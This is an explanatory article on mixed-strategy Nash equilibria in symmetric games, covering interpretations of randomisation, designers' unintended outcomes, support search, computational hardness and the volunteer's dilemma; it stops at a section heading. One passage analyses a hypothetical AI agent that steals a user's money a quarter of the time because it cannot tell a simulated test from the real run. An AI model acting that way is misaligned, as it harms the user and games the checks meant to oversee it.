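# Mixed-strategy Nash equilibria in symmetric games, and why equilibrium outcomes differ from what the designer intended

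## Games, random choice and the designer's aim

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, participants choose at random, with a fixed probability for each action. These equilibria matter to anyone who writes rules for others, such as a regulator, an auctioneer or an engineer who builds a system of interacting AI agents. Because the probabilities depend on the payoffs and not on the rule-writer's aims, play can settle into an unintended pattern.

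The mathematician John Nash developed the concept of equilibrium that bears his name as a graduate student at Princeton. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had introduced economists to game theory in a 1944 book, which dealt mainly with two-player games of pure conflict and with coalitions. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed instead that each player acts without collaborating or communicating with the others. According to Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a Nobel seminar, he had the definition and a proof of existence by November 1949, fourteen months after he arrived at Princeton. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Some games have none if they may not. In Matching Pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same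 face and the other wins if they differ, so whatever faces they choose, the loser would rather have turned their coin over.

### A game in one table

Suppose two farms draw water from one well, and each decides at the start of the season whether to draw moderately or heavily. If both draw moderately, both do well. If only one draws heavily, it does slightly better still, at its neighbour's expense. If both draw heavily, the well runs dry. The farms are the players, the two ways of drawing water are their actions, and a payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the farm that chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the farm that chooses the column. The numbers come from an example in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001), and the well story is only an illustration.

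| | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Heavy | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A best reply is an action that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If its neighbour draws moderately, a farm's best reply is to draw heavily, which earns 7 rather than 6. If its neighbour draws heavily, the best reply is to draw moderately, which earns 2 rather than 0. This is an anti-coordination game, meaning a two-action game in which the best reply is always the opposite of the other player's action. In a coordination game, the best reply is to copy the other player. A Nash equilibrium gives each player a strategy that is a best reply to the others' strategies. The well game has two equilibria in which neither farm chooses at random, and in each of them one farm draws heavily while the other draws moderately. Moderation by both is not an equilibrium, because either farm could raise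 its payoff from 6 to 7 by drawing heavily instead.

A pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to several. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If the neighbour draws moderately with probability 2/3, drawing moderately earns an expected 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 4⅔, and drawing heavily earns 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 0 = 4⅔. Any mixture of the two also earns 4⅔, because its expected payoff is a weighted average of two equal numbers. Drawing moderately with probability 2/3 is therefore one of many best replies, and both farms doing so is a third Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium, both farms draw moderately 4/9 of the time, exactly one draws heavily 4/9 of the time, and both draw heavily and run the well dry 1/9 of the time.

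Predicting a mixed equilibrium requires knowing how strongly the players prefer one outcome to another, including how they feel about risk, and not just how they rank the outcomes. Changing both 7s in the table to 8s leaves each farm's ranking of the four outcomes the same but lowers the equilibrium probability of moderation from 2/3 to 1/2.

The theory also makes the questionable assumption that people compare gambles by expected payoff. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter (Osborne, 2004), describes a well-known counterexample. Many people say they would take $2 million for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $10 million, an 89% chance of $2 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $10 million to an 11% chance of $2 million, and no set of payoff numbers can represent both preferences. Those choices were hypothetical, and Osborne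 adds that few such inconsistencies appear in experiments with ordinary stakes. He keeps the assumption, as does most of the field.

### Symmetric games and symmetric equilibria

The well treats the two farms alike. In general, write u1(x, y) for player 1's payoff when player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, and u2(x, y) for player 2's payoff from the same pair. A two-player game is symmetric if both players have the same actions and

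u1(x, y) = u2(y, x)

for every pair of actions. In words, swapping the actions swaps the payoffs, so that a player's result depends on what the two of them did and not on which of them was called player 1. At the well, a farm that draws heavily against a moderate neighbour gets 7 whether it sits in the rows or in the columns.

A symmetric equilibrium is something else: an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. Symmetry of the game is a fact about the rules, and a symmetric game can easily have lopsided equilibria. Both of the well's pure equilibria are lopsided, since they give the farms different actions and very different payoffs, 7 and 2. The only symmetric equilibrium is the mixed one. (Nash also proved that a finite symmetric game always has a symmetric equilibrium, though it may be a mixed one.)

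Which kind of equilibrium to expect depends on whether the players can tell themselves apart. In Osborne's example, each witness to a crime would like somebody else to call the police. If the witnesses differ visibly, they can sustain a custom that the oldest one calls. If they come from one population and have noticed no differences among themselves, they have no way to assign the roles, and Osborne finds the symmetric equilibrium more compelling. Similarly, an old right of first use could settle which farm draws heavily, but two newcomers with identical permits have no such right to settle it.

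### Why would anyone randomise?

At the mixed equilibrium a farm earns 4⅔ whatever it does, so it has no reason either to avoid the 2/3 mixture or to adopt it. Osborne considers this a real weakness of mixed equilibria in general. One farm's 2/3 mixture leaves the *other* farm indifferent between its actions, though Osborne adds that neither farm need intend this. Random play can last only if both actions earn the same, since a farm that earned more from one of them would take that action every time. Theorists have given four answers to the question of what the probabilities describe.

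A mixed strategy can be interpreted literally, as players deliberately using a random device. Poker players bluff and tax authorities audit at random, but Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that the equilibrium explains why they do so. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know how often it audits, and it is not indifferent between audit rates. Children who play Matching Pennies with their fingers seem to be trying to guess each other's choices and mislead each other rather than randomising.

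An older defence of literal mixing is that it conceals what a player will do. Reny and Robson revive it in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* by supposing that each player sees some chance that the opponent will find out the strategy in advance. In Matching Pennies that is a good reason to mix, because an opponent who learns that a player always shows heads will win every round, but gains nothing from learning that the player tosses the coin. It is a poor reason at the well, because a farm that plans to draw heavily wants its neighbour to find out and draw less.

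Alternatively, the probabilities can be shares of a population in which nobody randomises. If there are many such wells, each shared by two farms picked at random, two-thirds of the farms could always draw moderately and one-third always draw heavily. Each farm then faces a moderate neighbour with probability 2/3, so the arithmetic is unchanged and one well in nine runs dry. Nash described this interpretation as "mass action" in his 1950 thesis but, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, never published it elsewhere. Osborne and Rubinstein consider the account incomplete unless it specifies the forces that hold the shares at those values.

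Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, develop a view in which each player picks a definite action rather than randomising, the others do not know which, and the mixed strategy is their conjecture about it. They prove that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both payoff functions, knows that the other is rational (that is, maximises expected payoff given their beliefs), and knows the other's conjecture. If the column player thinks the row player might choose a certain action, that action must be a best reply to the row player's conjecture, because the column player knows the row player's payoffs and conjecture and knows that the row player is rational. The same holds the other way round, so each conjecture puts weight only on best replies to the other, and the two form a Nash equilibrium.

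The requirements are stronger with three or more players. The players' beliefs must stem from a common starting point, and their conjectures must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In Osborne and Rubinstein's view, this reading predicts very little. At the well, it permits any combination of actions, including one that leaves the well dry, because both actions are best replies to the belief that the neighbour is moderate with probability 2/3.

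The last answer is due to the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1973, and it goes by the name of purification. It begins from the thought that a payoff table is never quite accurate. Let each farm have a small private cost of drawing moderately, t, which only that farm knows and which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and e (a negative cost is a slight liking for moderation). Let q be the probability that the neighbour draws moderately. Moderation now earns 2 + 4q − t and heavy drawing earns 7q, so a farm should be moderate whenever its t is below 2 − 3q. In a symmetric equilibrium the probability that t falls below that threshold must itself equal q:

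q = (2 − 3q + e) / 2e, which gives q = (2 + e) / (3 + 2e).

With e = 0.1 the farms are moderate about 65.6% of the time, and as e shrinks towards zero the figure approaches 2/3. Almost every farm strictly prefers the action it takes, but the choice looks random to its neighbour, who cannot see the farm's private cost.

Harsanyi proved that this works for the equilibria of almost all finite games if the private disturbances are independent between players. Players then no longer have to choose the right probabilities while indifferent between their options, which was the hardest part of the puzzle to explain. Each farm must still have a fair idea of how often its neighbours will hold back.

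All four accounts give the same probabilities, but they differ in what an observer would see. The same farms draw heavily every year if the mixture describes shares of the population, whereas each farm's draw varies from year to year if it tosses a coin.

### What the designer wants, and three ways to miss it

A designer is whoever chooses the rules or payoffs of a game to bring about a certain outcome. In the well example, this might be a water authority that issues the permits. The designer chooses a mechanism, which consists of the messages or actions open to the players and the rule that turns them into an outcome. In a sealed-bid auction, the messages are bids, and the rule determines the winner and the price.

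The designer's target, or social choice function, assigns a wanted outcome to every possible state of the players' preferences. It has to cover every state because the designer rarely knows the players' actual preferences. For example, an auctioneer who wants a painting to go to the person who values it most doesn't know beforehand who that is. An unwanted equilibrium is one whose outcome differs from the target. A mechanism achieves full implementation if every equilibrium, in every state, gives the wanted outcome.

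The outcome can differ from what the designer intended in three ways. The only equilibrium may be a bad one; there may be several equilibria, and the players may settle on a wrong one; or the players may not play an equilibrium at all.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard case of a single bad equilibrium. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, made it up in 1950 for a seminar for psychologists at Stanford, and Kuhn recalls that Tucker meant it to show that equilibria can be socially undesirable. In Osborne's version, two suspects each get 2 if both keep quiet and 1 if both inform on each other, while a lone informer gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Informing pays more whatever the other suspect does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0). Allowing the suspects to randomise changes nothing, because no equilibrium, mixed or pure, puts any probability on an action that is worse in every case. Players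 who reason perfectly end up with 1 each, so a designer who wanted them to get 2 each can only change the game. The same problem arises when a game has several equilibria and all of them are bad. For example, a water authority may want both farms to use the well moderately, but none of the well's three equilibria reliably produces that outcome.

If the authority aims only to keep the well from running dry, both lopsided equilibria meet the target but the mixed one fails it one time in nine. Whether the target is always met therefore depends on which equilibrium the farms play. Osborne has a simpler example, in which the players want the same outcome. Two pedestrians approach each other, and each gets 1 if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and 0 if they collide. "Everyone keeps left" is an equilibrium and so is "everyone keeps right". There is also a symmetric equilibrium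 in which each picks a side by tossing a coin, and half of all encounters then end in a collision.

A designer who checks only that keeping left is an equilibrium has not ensured that people will keep left, because choosing sides by coin toss is also an equilibrium. The coin-tossing equilibrium looks fragile on a real pavement, since the smallest majority for one side gives everybody a reason to join it. At the well, by contrast, the mixture tends to restore itself, because moderation becomes the better choice when too many farms draw heavily.

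The players may not be in equilibrium. Nash's thesis gives two arguments for expecting equilibrium, one from the experience of large populations and one from what rational players would predict about each other, but both have limits. In Osborne's account, experience supports equilibrium when a few newcomers join a population with settled habits and learn by watching. He leaves open what happens when many newcomers arrive together or when nobody has played before.

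In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can choose by reasoning alone, without predicting what the other will do. In many games, though, no action is worse than another whatever the other player does, so this reasoning can't eliminate any. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for two players require each to know the other's conjecture, which is a lot to expect of strangers. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so players may also reach an equilibrium by luck. Sensible players may also miss it. If each farm expects its neighbour to draw moderately in the first season, each will sensibly draw heavily and the well will run dry, although that pair of actions is not an equilibrium of the game.

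The authority could not tell from one dry well what had gone wrong. A well can run dry because farms misjudge each other, but it can also run dry when they play the mixed equilibrium exactly. The authority would need records from many wells or many seasons to see whether wells run dry about one time in nine or much more often. Only then could it decide whether to change the permits or let the farms learn what their neighbours do.

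## Deriving the mixed equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game

The probability of 2/3 at the well comes from a short calculation that works for any symmetric game with two players and two actions. Let the actions be A and B, and let a, b, c and d be a player's payoffs for the four combinations of actions.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | a | b |
| Play B | c | d |

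One set of letters is enough, because in a symmetric game the other player faces the same table. Suppose the other player chooses A with probability p. Playing A then earns pa + (1 − p)b on average, and playing B earns pc + (1 − p)d. For random play to last, every action that a player mixes over must yield the same expected payoff, a requirement called the indifference condition. Setting the two expressions equal and collecting terms gives

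p(a − c) = (1 − p)(d − b),

and solving for p gives the equilibrium probability of A:

p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

The difference a − c is the advantage of A over B against an opponent who plays A, and d − b is the advantage of B over A against an opponent who plays B. To find what the players earn, put p* back into pa + (1 − p)b. The numerator becomes a(d − b) + b(a − c), the two ab terms cancel, and the equilibrium payoff is

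(ad − bc) / (a − b − c + d).

In the well example, where A is moderation, a = 6, b = 2, c = 7 and d = 0. The formulas give p* = (−2)/(−3) = 2/3 and a payoff of (−14)/(−3) = 4⅔, as before.

p* depends only on the two differences. If each farm received a bonus of 3 whenever its *neighbour* drew moderately, both a and c would rise by 3. Each farm would gain 2 on average, but p* would stay at 2/3, so the farms would behave as before.

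### Four kinds of two-action game

The formula gives a number strictly between 0 and 1 only when a − c and d − b have the same sign. Symmetric two-action games without ties fall into four kinds, according to the signs of these two differences.

| a − c | d − b | Kind of game | All its equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | A dominates | both play A |
| negative | positive | B dominates | both play B |
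| positive | positive | coordination | both play A; both play B; both mix with p* |
| negative | negative | anti-coordination | one plays A and the other B; the reverse; both mix with p* |

An action dominates another if it earns more whatever the opponent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, informing dominates silence, and the formula fails. With silence as A, the payoffs are a = 2, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 1, so the differences are −1 and 1 and the denominator is zero. If a lone informer got 5 instead of 3, the formula would give a "probability" of −1/2. Checking that the two differences have the same sign before using the formula avoids both problems.

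The lists of equilibria are complete because a player's expected payoff is linear in their probability of playing A, as Osborne derives from the payoff expressions. The best reply is therefore all A, all B or, if both actions give the same expected payoff, any probability of playing A. Without ties, the two actions give different payoffs against a pure strategy, so no equilibrium pairs a pure strategy with a mixed one. If both players mix, each must make the other indifferent, and p* is the only probability that does so. The mixed equilibrium is therefore unique, and it is symmetric even though the argument does not assume symmetry.

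Ties can produce infinitely many equilibria. If a = c and b > d, a player who always chooses A leaves the other indifferent between A and B, and A is a best reply to any mixture the other chooses.

Herold and Kuzmics (2024), in *Farkas' Lemma and Complete Indifference*, sort the games by the same two differences and extend the idea to any number of actions. An opponent can make a player indifferent between all their actions unless some mixture of those actions beats another mixture against everything the opponent can do. With two actions, the condition is that neither action dominates the other. The condition is necessary for an equilibrium in which a player uses every action, so checking it is often a quick way to show that a game has no such equilibrium.

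### Hawk–Dove

Biologists use the Hawk–Dove game to model animals contesting food or territory. Suppose the prize is worth 2 and each player either fights or yields. A fighter who meets a yielder takes the whole prize, and two yielders share it. If both fight, each is equally likely to win the prize or suffer an injury worth −4, so each has an expected payoff of (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

| | Fight | Yield |
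|---|---|---|
| Fight | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Yield | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

With fighting as A, a − c and d − b are both −1, so this is an anti-coordination game and p* = (−1)/(−2) = 1/2. Each player fights half the time. A quarter of encounters end in a fight, a quarter end in sharing, and in the remaining half one player takes everything. The equilibrium payoff is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, half of what each player would get if both always yielded.

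For a prize V and an injury cost C greater than V, the same steps give an equilibrium in which each player fights with probability V/C and has an expected payoff of (V/2)(1 − V/C). If V exceeds C, fighting is the dominant strategy.

An exercise in Osborne's chapter derives the payoffs from the gambles that players would accept. Let the payoff be 0 from a fight and 1 from yielding to an aggressor. If a player considers yielding to an aggressor just as good as a lottery with a 2/3 chance of a fight and a 1/3 chance of sharing, then sharing must be worth 3. If sharing is also just as good as an even chance of a fight or of taking the whole prize, then the whole prize must be worth 6. The formula now gives a fighting probability of (−3)/(−4) = 3/4 and a payoff of 1.5. These players fight more often than those in the first example because they consider a fight less bad compared with the other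 outcomes.

### When nothing distinguishes the players

Hawk–Dove also has two pure equilibria, in which one player fights and the other yields. These waste nothing, since one player gets the prize and nobody gets hurt. But, as with the lopsided equilibria at the well, the players need some way to settle who takes which role. Two strangers who reason the same way from the same facts will choose the same strategy, and fighting with probability 1/2 is the only strategy that is a best reply to itself.

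If nothing determines which player takes which role, aiming for a pure equilibrium can be worse than mixing. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2025) gives an example based on Chicken, another anti-coordination game, with a = 0, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −10. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player takes the cautious first action with probability 0.9 and gets an expected payoff of −0.1 by the formula, though the paper gives 0.1. If each player instead picks the asymmetric equilibrium that favours them, both take the second action and get −10.

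Sometimes players cannot tell the *actions* apart. In another of their examples, two players each choose one of four colours and get nothing unless they match. Matching on any colour is a pure equilibrium, which pays each player 10 for red and 12 for yellow, blue or green. Without a convention, players have no reason to pick one of the last three over the others. If they treat the three alike, they match a third of the time and earn 4 on average, so red is the better choice. If the game repeats, they can coordinate through random choices instead of a convention. Each player first picks one of the three at random. After a mismatch, each keeps their own colour or takes the other's with equal probability, and once they match, they keep that colour. Over many rounds, their average payoff approaches 12.

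Tewolde and colleagues also consider a case in which the two players are runs of the same program. An AI agent looking after a user's money can invest it, for a payoff of 1, or steal it, for a payoff of 3. The user first runs the agent once in simulation. If the agent steals there, the user withholds the money and the agent gets 0. The agent cannot distinguish the simulation from the real run, so it has to steal with the same probability in both.

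The two-action formula also applies here if we treat the runs as two players who share one payoff and whose roles, simulated or real, depend on a secret coin toss. If both would invest, the payoff is 1, and if both would steal, it is 0. If exactly one would steal, the payoff is 3 or 0 depending on which one is simulated, or 3/2 on average. So a = 1, b = c = 3/2 and d = 0, and the probability of investing is (−3/2)/(−2) = 3/4. The agent steals a quarter of the time and has an expected payoff of 9/8. Two runs that could adopt different strategies would get 3/2, and runs that knew which of them was real would get 3. The user is therefore only partly protected, and only if the runs can't tell which of them is real.

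### Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes

With three actions, the indifference condition becomes two equations instead of one. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper. Let the loser pay the winner a stake that depends on the match: x when rock beats scissors, y when paper beats rock, and z when scissors beats paper. If the opponent plays the three actions with probabilities R, P and S, the expected payoffs are

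rock: xS − yP
paper: yR − zS
scissors: zP − xR.

Whatever one player wins the other loses, so a strategy that meets itself earns zero on average. In a symmetric equilibrium that uses all three actions, they all earn the same and their average is zero, so each of them earns zero. It follows that xS = yP, yR = zS and zP = xR, and hence

R : P : S = z : x : y.

Each action's probability is proportional to the stake of the match between the other two actions. With equal stakes, each has probability 1/3. If the stake on rock beating scissors doubles, the players choose rock 1/4 of the time, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4.

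Players choose rock less often after its prize doubles. If they kept the old probabilities, rock would earn more than paper, and everyone would switch to it. For rock to earn no more than the other moves, players must choose paper, which beats rock, twice as often as scissors, which loses to rock.

The equilibrium also depends on who pays for the bonus. Suppose that a win with rock earns 2 but the loser still pays only 1, and a third party covers the difference. The indifference equations then give probabilities of 1/3 for rock, 5/12 for paper and 1/4 for scissors, and every action has an expected payoff of 1/12. In this version, the bonus does not change the frequency of rock but shifts weight from scissors to paper.

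### Searching over supports

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions it plays with positive probability. The rock-paper-scissors calculation assumed that all three actions were in the support, which may not hold in other games. Osborne gives a test that covers every case: in an equilibrium, all actions in a player's support give the same expected payoff, and no action outside it gives a higher one. The test leads to the following procedure for finding a symmetric equilibrium.

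1. Guess a support.
2. Solve for the probabilities that make all of its actions earn the same.
3. Discard the guess if any of the probabilities is zero or negative, or if there is no solution.
4. Check that no unused action would earn more.
5. Repeat for every other support.

The fourth step is easy to forget because a two-action game with both actions in use leaves nothing more to check. In the three-action game below, each entry is the payoff to the player who chooses the row. The payoffs fit one of the patterns that Herold and Kuzmics identify.

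| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

There are seven supports to try. None of the three single actions works, since Y is the best reply to X, and X is the best reply to both Y and Z. Y and Z together fail because Z earns more than Y against both Y and Z, so a player can't be indifferent between them.

If players mix only X and Y, each with probability 1/2, both actions earn 2. This is not an equilibrium, because Z earns ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 against that mixture, so a player would switch to Z. Mixing only X and Z also fails. The two-action formula gives X a probability of 3/5 and both actions a payoff of 1.6, but Y would earn 2.4.

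The remaining case is that players mix over all three strategies. X earns four times the probability that the opponent plays something other than X, and Y earns four times the probability that the opponent plays X. These payoffs must be equal, so X has probability 1/2 and both strategies earn 2. For Z to earn 2 as well, Y and Z must each have probability 1/4. This is the game's only symmetric equilibrium. If the players could tell which of them was which, one would play X and the other Y, which is also an equilibrium and gives each player 4, twice as much.

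Herold and Kuzmics use such checks to list every symmetric three-action game without ties whose only symmetric equilibrium uses all three actions. After rescaling the payoffs and relabelling the actions, they find six families. Rock-paper-scissors belongs to one and the game above to another.

Searching for all equilibria, symmetric or not, takes far more work. Osborne counts 49 pairs of supports when two players have three actions each, since each player's seven supports can be paired with any of the other's seven. Looking only for symmetric equilibria reduces the 49 to seven. But with n actions there are 2ⁿ − 1 supports, which is more than a million at n = 20.

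A recent result halves the number of supports to check in some games. According to *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026), if a symmetric two-player game has a unique equilibrium, and removing the same actions for both players always leaves a game with a unique equilibrium, then each of these equilibria has an odd number of actions in its support. Rock-paper-scissors meets this condition because in any pair of its actions, one dominates the other, so pairs don't need checking. The X, Y, Z game doesn't meet it because X and Y alone form an anti-coordination game with three equilibria.

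### What the theory guarantees

The search must succeed for some support, because Nash proved that every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium. For two players, his proof runs roughly as follows. Given a mixed strategy s, a rule adds weight to every action that earns more against s than s earns against itself, in proportion to the excess, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. The result is always a mixed strategy and changes continuously with s, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the rule leaves at least one strategy unchanged.

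The unchanged strategy s must be a best reply to itself. Its payoff is the average of the payoffs to the actions it uses, so at least one of those actions does no better than the average and gains no weight. If another action gained weight, the rescaling would reduce the first action's share, and s would change. So no action does better against s than s itself does, and both players using s is an equilibrium.

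Cheng, Reeves and colleagues (2004) show in *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* that a symmetric game in which each player has two actions also always has a pure equilibrium, however many players there are. The guarantee does not extend to games with more actions. The table of four kinds shows the two-player case. With more players, if neither everyone choosing A nor everyone choosing B is an equilibrium, a player gains by switching to B when all the others choose A, and by switching to A when all the others choose B. Somewhere between these extremes there is a number of A-players at which no one gains by switching.

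Different equilibria may satisfy the two theorems, as in Hawk–Dove. Rock-paper-scissors, with its third action, has no pure equilibrium at all.

Matching Pennies has no pure equilibrium either, but it doesn't contradict the two-action theorem. Only one player wants the coins to match, so swapping the players changes the game. *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019) distinguishes the standard kind of symmetry from the kind Matching Pennies has. Nash's definition covers both, because it allows actions to be relabeled when the players are swapped. Tewolde and colleagues explain that his theorem holds for this broader definition, so some equilibrium respects all of a game's symmetries at once. These symmetries can reveal an equilibrium without algebra. In rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes, replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock leaves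 the game unchanged, and the only strategy that treats the three actions alike plays each with probability 1/3.

In two-player zero-sum games, where each player's gain is the other's loss, there is a much shorter proof that a symmetric equilibrium exists, which assumes only that the game has some equilibrium. Fey (2011), in *Symmetric Games With Only Asymmetric Equilibria*, starts from an equilibrium in which one player uses strategy s and the other uses t. By symmetry, the players can swap strategies and still be in equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies in these games are interchangeable, so it is also an equilibrium for both players to use s. This also explains the result in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2011) that such a game has a pure equilibrium exactly when it is not a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors, in which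 every action loses to some other action.

Fey's main result is that the guarantee can fail when players have infinitely many actions. In one of his examples, two players each name a number from 0 to 1, and both receive the larger of the two, except that both receive nothing if both say 1. If one player says 1 and the other says anything less, both get the maximum and neither can gain by changing. But no strategy is a best reply to itself. If a strategy says 1 with some positive probability, an opponent does better to name a number just below 1. If it never says 1, the opponent does best by always saying 1.

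If players can only say multiples of 0.01, the game is finite, so a symmetric equilibrium exists. By the two-action formula, each player says 1 with probability 1/101 and 0.99 otherwise. As the grid gets finer, the probability of saying 1 approaches zero and the lower number approaches 1, so in the limit both players say 1 and get nothing.

Fey adds that even approximate equilibria of his examples must be asymmetric, but that appears to be a mistake for this game. If both players say 0.99, neither can gain more than 0.01 by changing. The game has no exact symmetric equilibrium, but this matters little in practice here, and it can't happen in a game with finitely many actions.

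### How hard equilibria are to find

Nash's proof shows that an equilibrium exists but does not give an efficient way to find it. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Searching over supports is not efficient, because the number of supports doubles with each added action.

Tewolde and colleagues show that finding a symmetric equilibrium is in general PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, by the kind of argument behind Brouwer's theorem. "Complete" means as hard as any problem in the class, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving such problems. Around 1950, Gale, Kuhn and Tucker had already found a way to turn any two-player game into a symmetric one whose symmetric equilibria yield equilibria of the original, so symmetric games are in general no easier to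 solve than other two-player games. Tewolde and colleagues add that they are no harder either, even if the equilibrium must respect symmetries among the actions.

Requiring symmetry can still turn an easy problem into a hard one. For example, we can start with any symmetric game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and add an action that pays both players −10 if both choose it and 2 if only one does. The new game has an obvious asymmetric equilibrium, in which one player takes the new action and the other takes any of the old ones. In a symmetric equilibrium, each player takes the new action with a small probability and otherwise plays a symmetric equilibrium of the original game, so finding it still requires finding a symmetric equilibrium of the original game.

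The same thing happens when the players' interests coincide completely. Finding some equilibrium is trivial, because the cell of the table with the highest payoff is one. But in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, Ghosh and Hollender (2024) prove that finding a symmetric equilibrium of such a two-player game is complete for CLS, a class inside PPAD. Roughly, CLS contains the problems that can be solved, though possibly very slowly, by gradient descent, which improves a solution by small steps in whichever direction helps most. Tewolde and colleagues, who proved the corresponding result for five players, conclude that a fundamentally faster method than gradient descent would require a major breakthrough in complexity theory.

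For two-player zero-sum games, Tewolde and colleagues give an efficient method for finding an equilibrium that respects all of the game's symmetries without first identifying them. The method chooses the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly. This efficiency is easily lost, since *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows that approximating an equilibrium is CLS-complete even when just two teammates face a single adversary.

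A designer who wants to rule out bad equilibria needs to know which equilibria a game has, and this is harder still to determine. *Settling Some Open Problems on 2-Player Symmetric Nash Equilibria* (Mehta, Vazirani and Yazdanbod, 2014) shows how to construct, from any two-player game, a symmetric game that has an asymmetric equilibrium exactly when the original has more than one equilibrium. Deciding whether a symmetric game has an asymmetric equilibrium is therefore NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve many problems widely believed to have no efficient method. *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (Bilò and Mavronicolas, 2019) shows that this remains true even when every payoff is 0 or 1. In these games it is also NP-hard to decide whether there is more than one equilibrium, or whether some equilibrium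 gives every player no more than a given payoff.

These are all worst-case results about games with ever more actions. A game with three actions can still be solved by hand, and one with fifteen by computer. Large games can also be manageable if they have enough symmetry, since Tewolde and colleagues show that the work depends mainly on the number of groups of interchangeable actions. The colour game has four actions but only two such groups, red and the rest, so checking three supports is enough to find every equilibrium that gives the other colours equal probability.

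## What mixing costs the designer, and how incentives misfire

When players mix, a designer's sensible decision can go wrong even in games small enough to solve by hand. Adding a backup can make a task less likely to get done, and raising a fine can leave violations as common as before.

### Backups that wait for each other

Engineers often try to make a task more reliable by giving several agents the means to do it. Suppose that any of n agents can raise an alarm. Every agent gains 1 if at least one of them raises it, and each agent who does so loses k, where 0 < k < 1. Diekmann (1985) analysed this game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, and Osborne's example of witnesses to a crime has the same structure.

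An agent who acts earns 1 − k for certain. An agent who waits earns 1 if somebody else acts and 0 otherwise. Let q be the probability that each agent waits. All n − 1 others then wait with probability q^(n−1), so acting and waiting earn the same when

1 − k = 1 − q^(n−1), which gives q = k^(1/(n−1)).

The probability that all n agents wait and nobody raises the alarm is qⁿ = k^(n/(n−1)). A lone agent always raises the alarm, because 1 − k > 0. The results for a cost of k = 0.25 are as follows.

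| Number of agents | Chance that each agent acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Adding the first backup raises the chance of failure from zero to 6%, and each further agent raises it more. Osborne traces the effect to the indifference condition. An agent is indifferent between acting and waiting only if the probability that all the others wait is k, regardless of group size. In a larger group, each agent's probability of waiting, q, must therefore be higher, so the chance that nobody acts, k × q, rises towards k. If ten agents each acted with probability 0.75, as they do in a pair, the alarm would fail less than once in a million times.

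Diekmann notes that the mixed equilibrium yields very low payoffs. Each agent expects 1 − k = 0.75, exactly what it would earn alone, so it gains nothing from having nine colleagues. If a duty roster assigned the task to one agent, that agent would earn 0.75 and the other nine would earn 1. This is also an equilibrium but, as Diekmann (1993) later pointed out, players usually can't reach it without coordination.

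Lowering the cost of acting reduces failures, but with ten agents, getting the failure rate down to 1% requires a cost of about 0.016, a sixteenth of the original. *Cooperation as a Volunteer's Dilemma and the Strategy of Conflict* suggests increasing the damage that failure causes, which makes it more likely that somebody volunteers. Doubling the damage to each of the ten agents reduces the failure rate from 21% to 10%. However, each failure is then twice as bad, so the expected damage per agent only falls from 0.21 to 0.20.

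A designer might instead require two agents to act, as a safeguard against mistakes. One of Osborne's exercises has four people and a good worth 1 to each of them, which they get only if at least two contribute. A contribution costs 3/8 even if it turns out to be wasted. It makes a difference only when exactly one of the other three contributes, so if each contributes with probability p, the indifference condition is

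3p(1 − p)² = 3/8.

Both p = 1/2 and p ≈ 0.19 solve this equation. Nobody contributing is also a symmetric equilibrium, because a lone contribution achieves nothing. The group gets the good 69% of the time at p = 1/2, 17% of the time at p ≈ 0.19, and never when nobody contributes.

### Collisions and the price of anarchy

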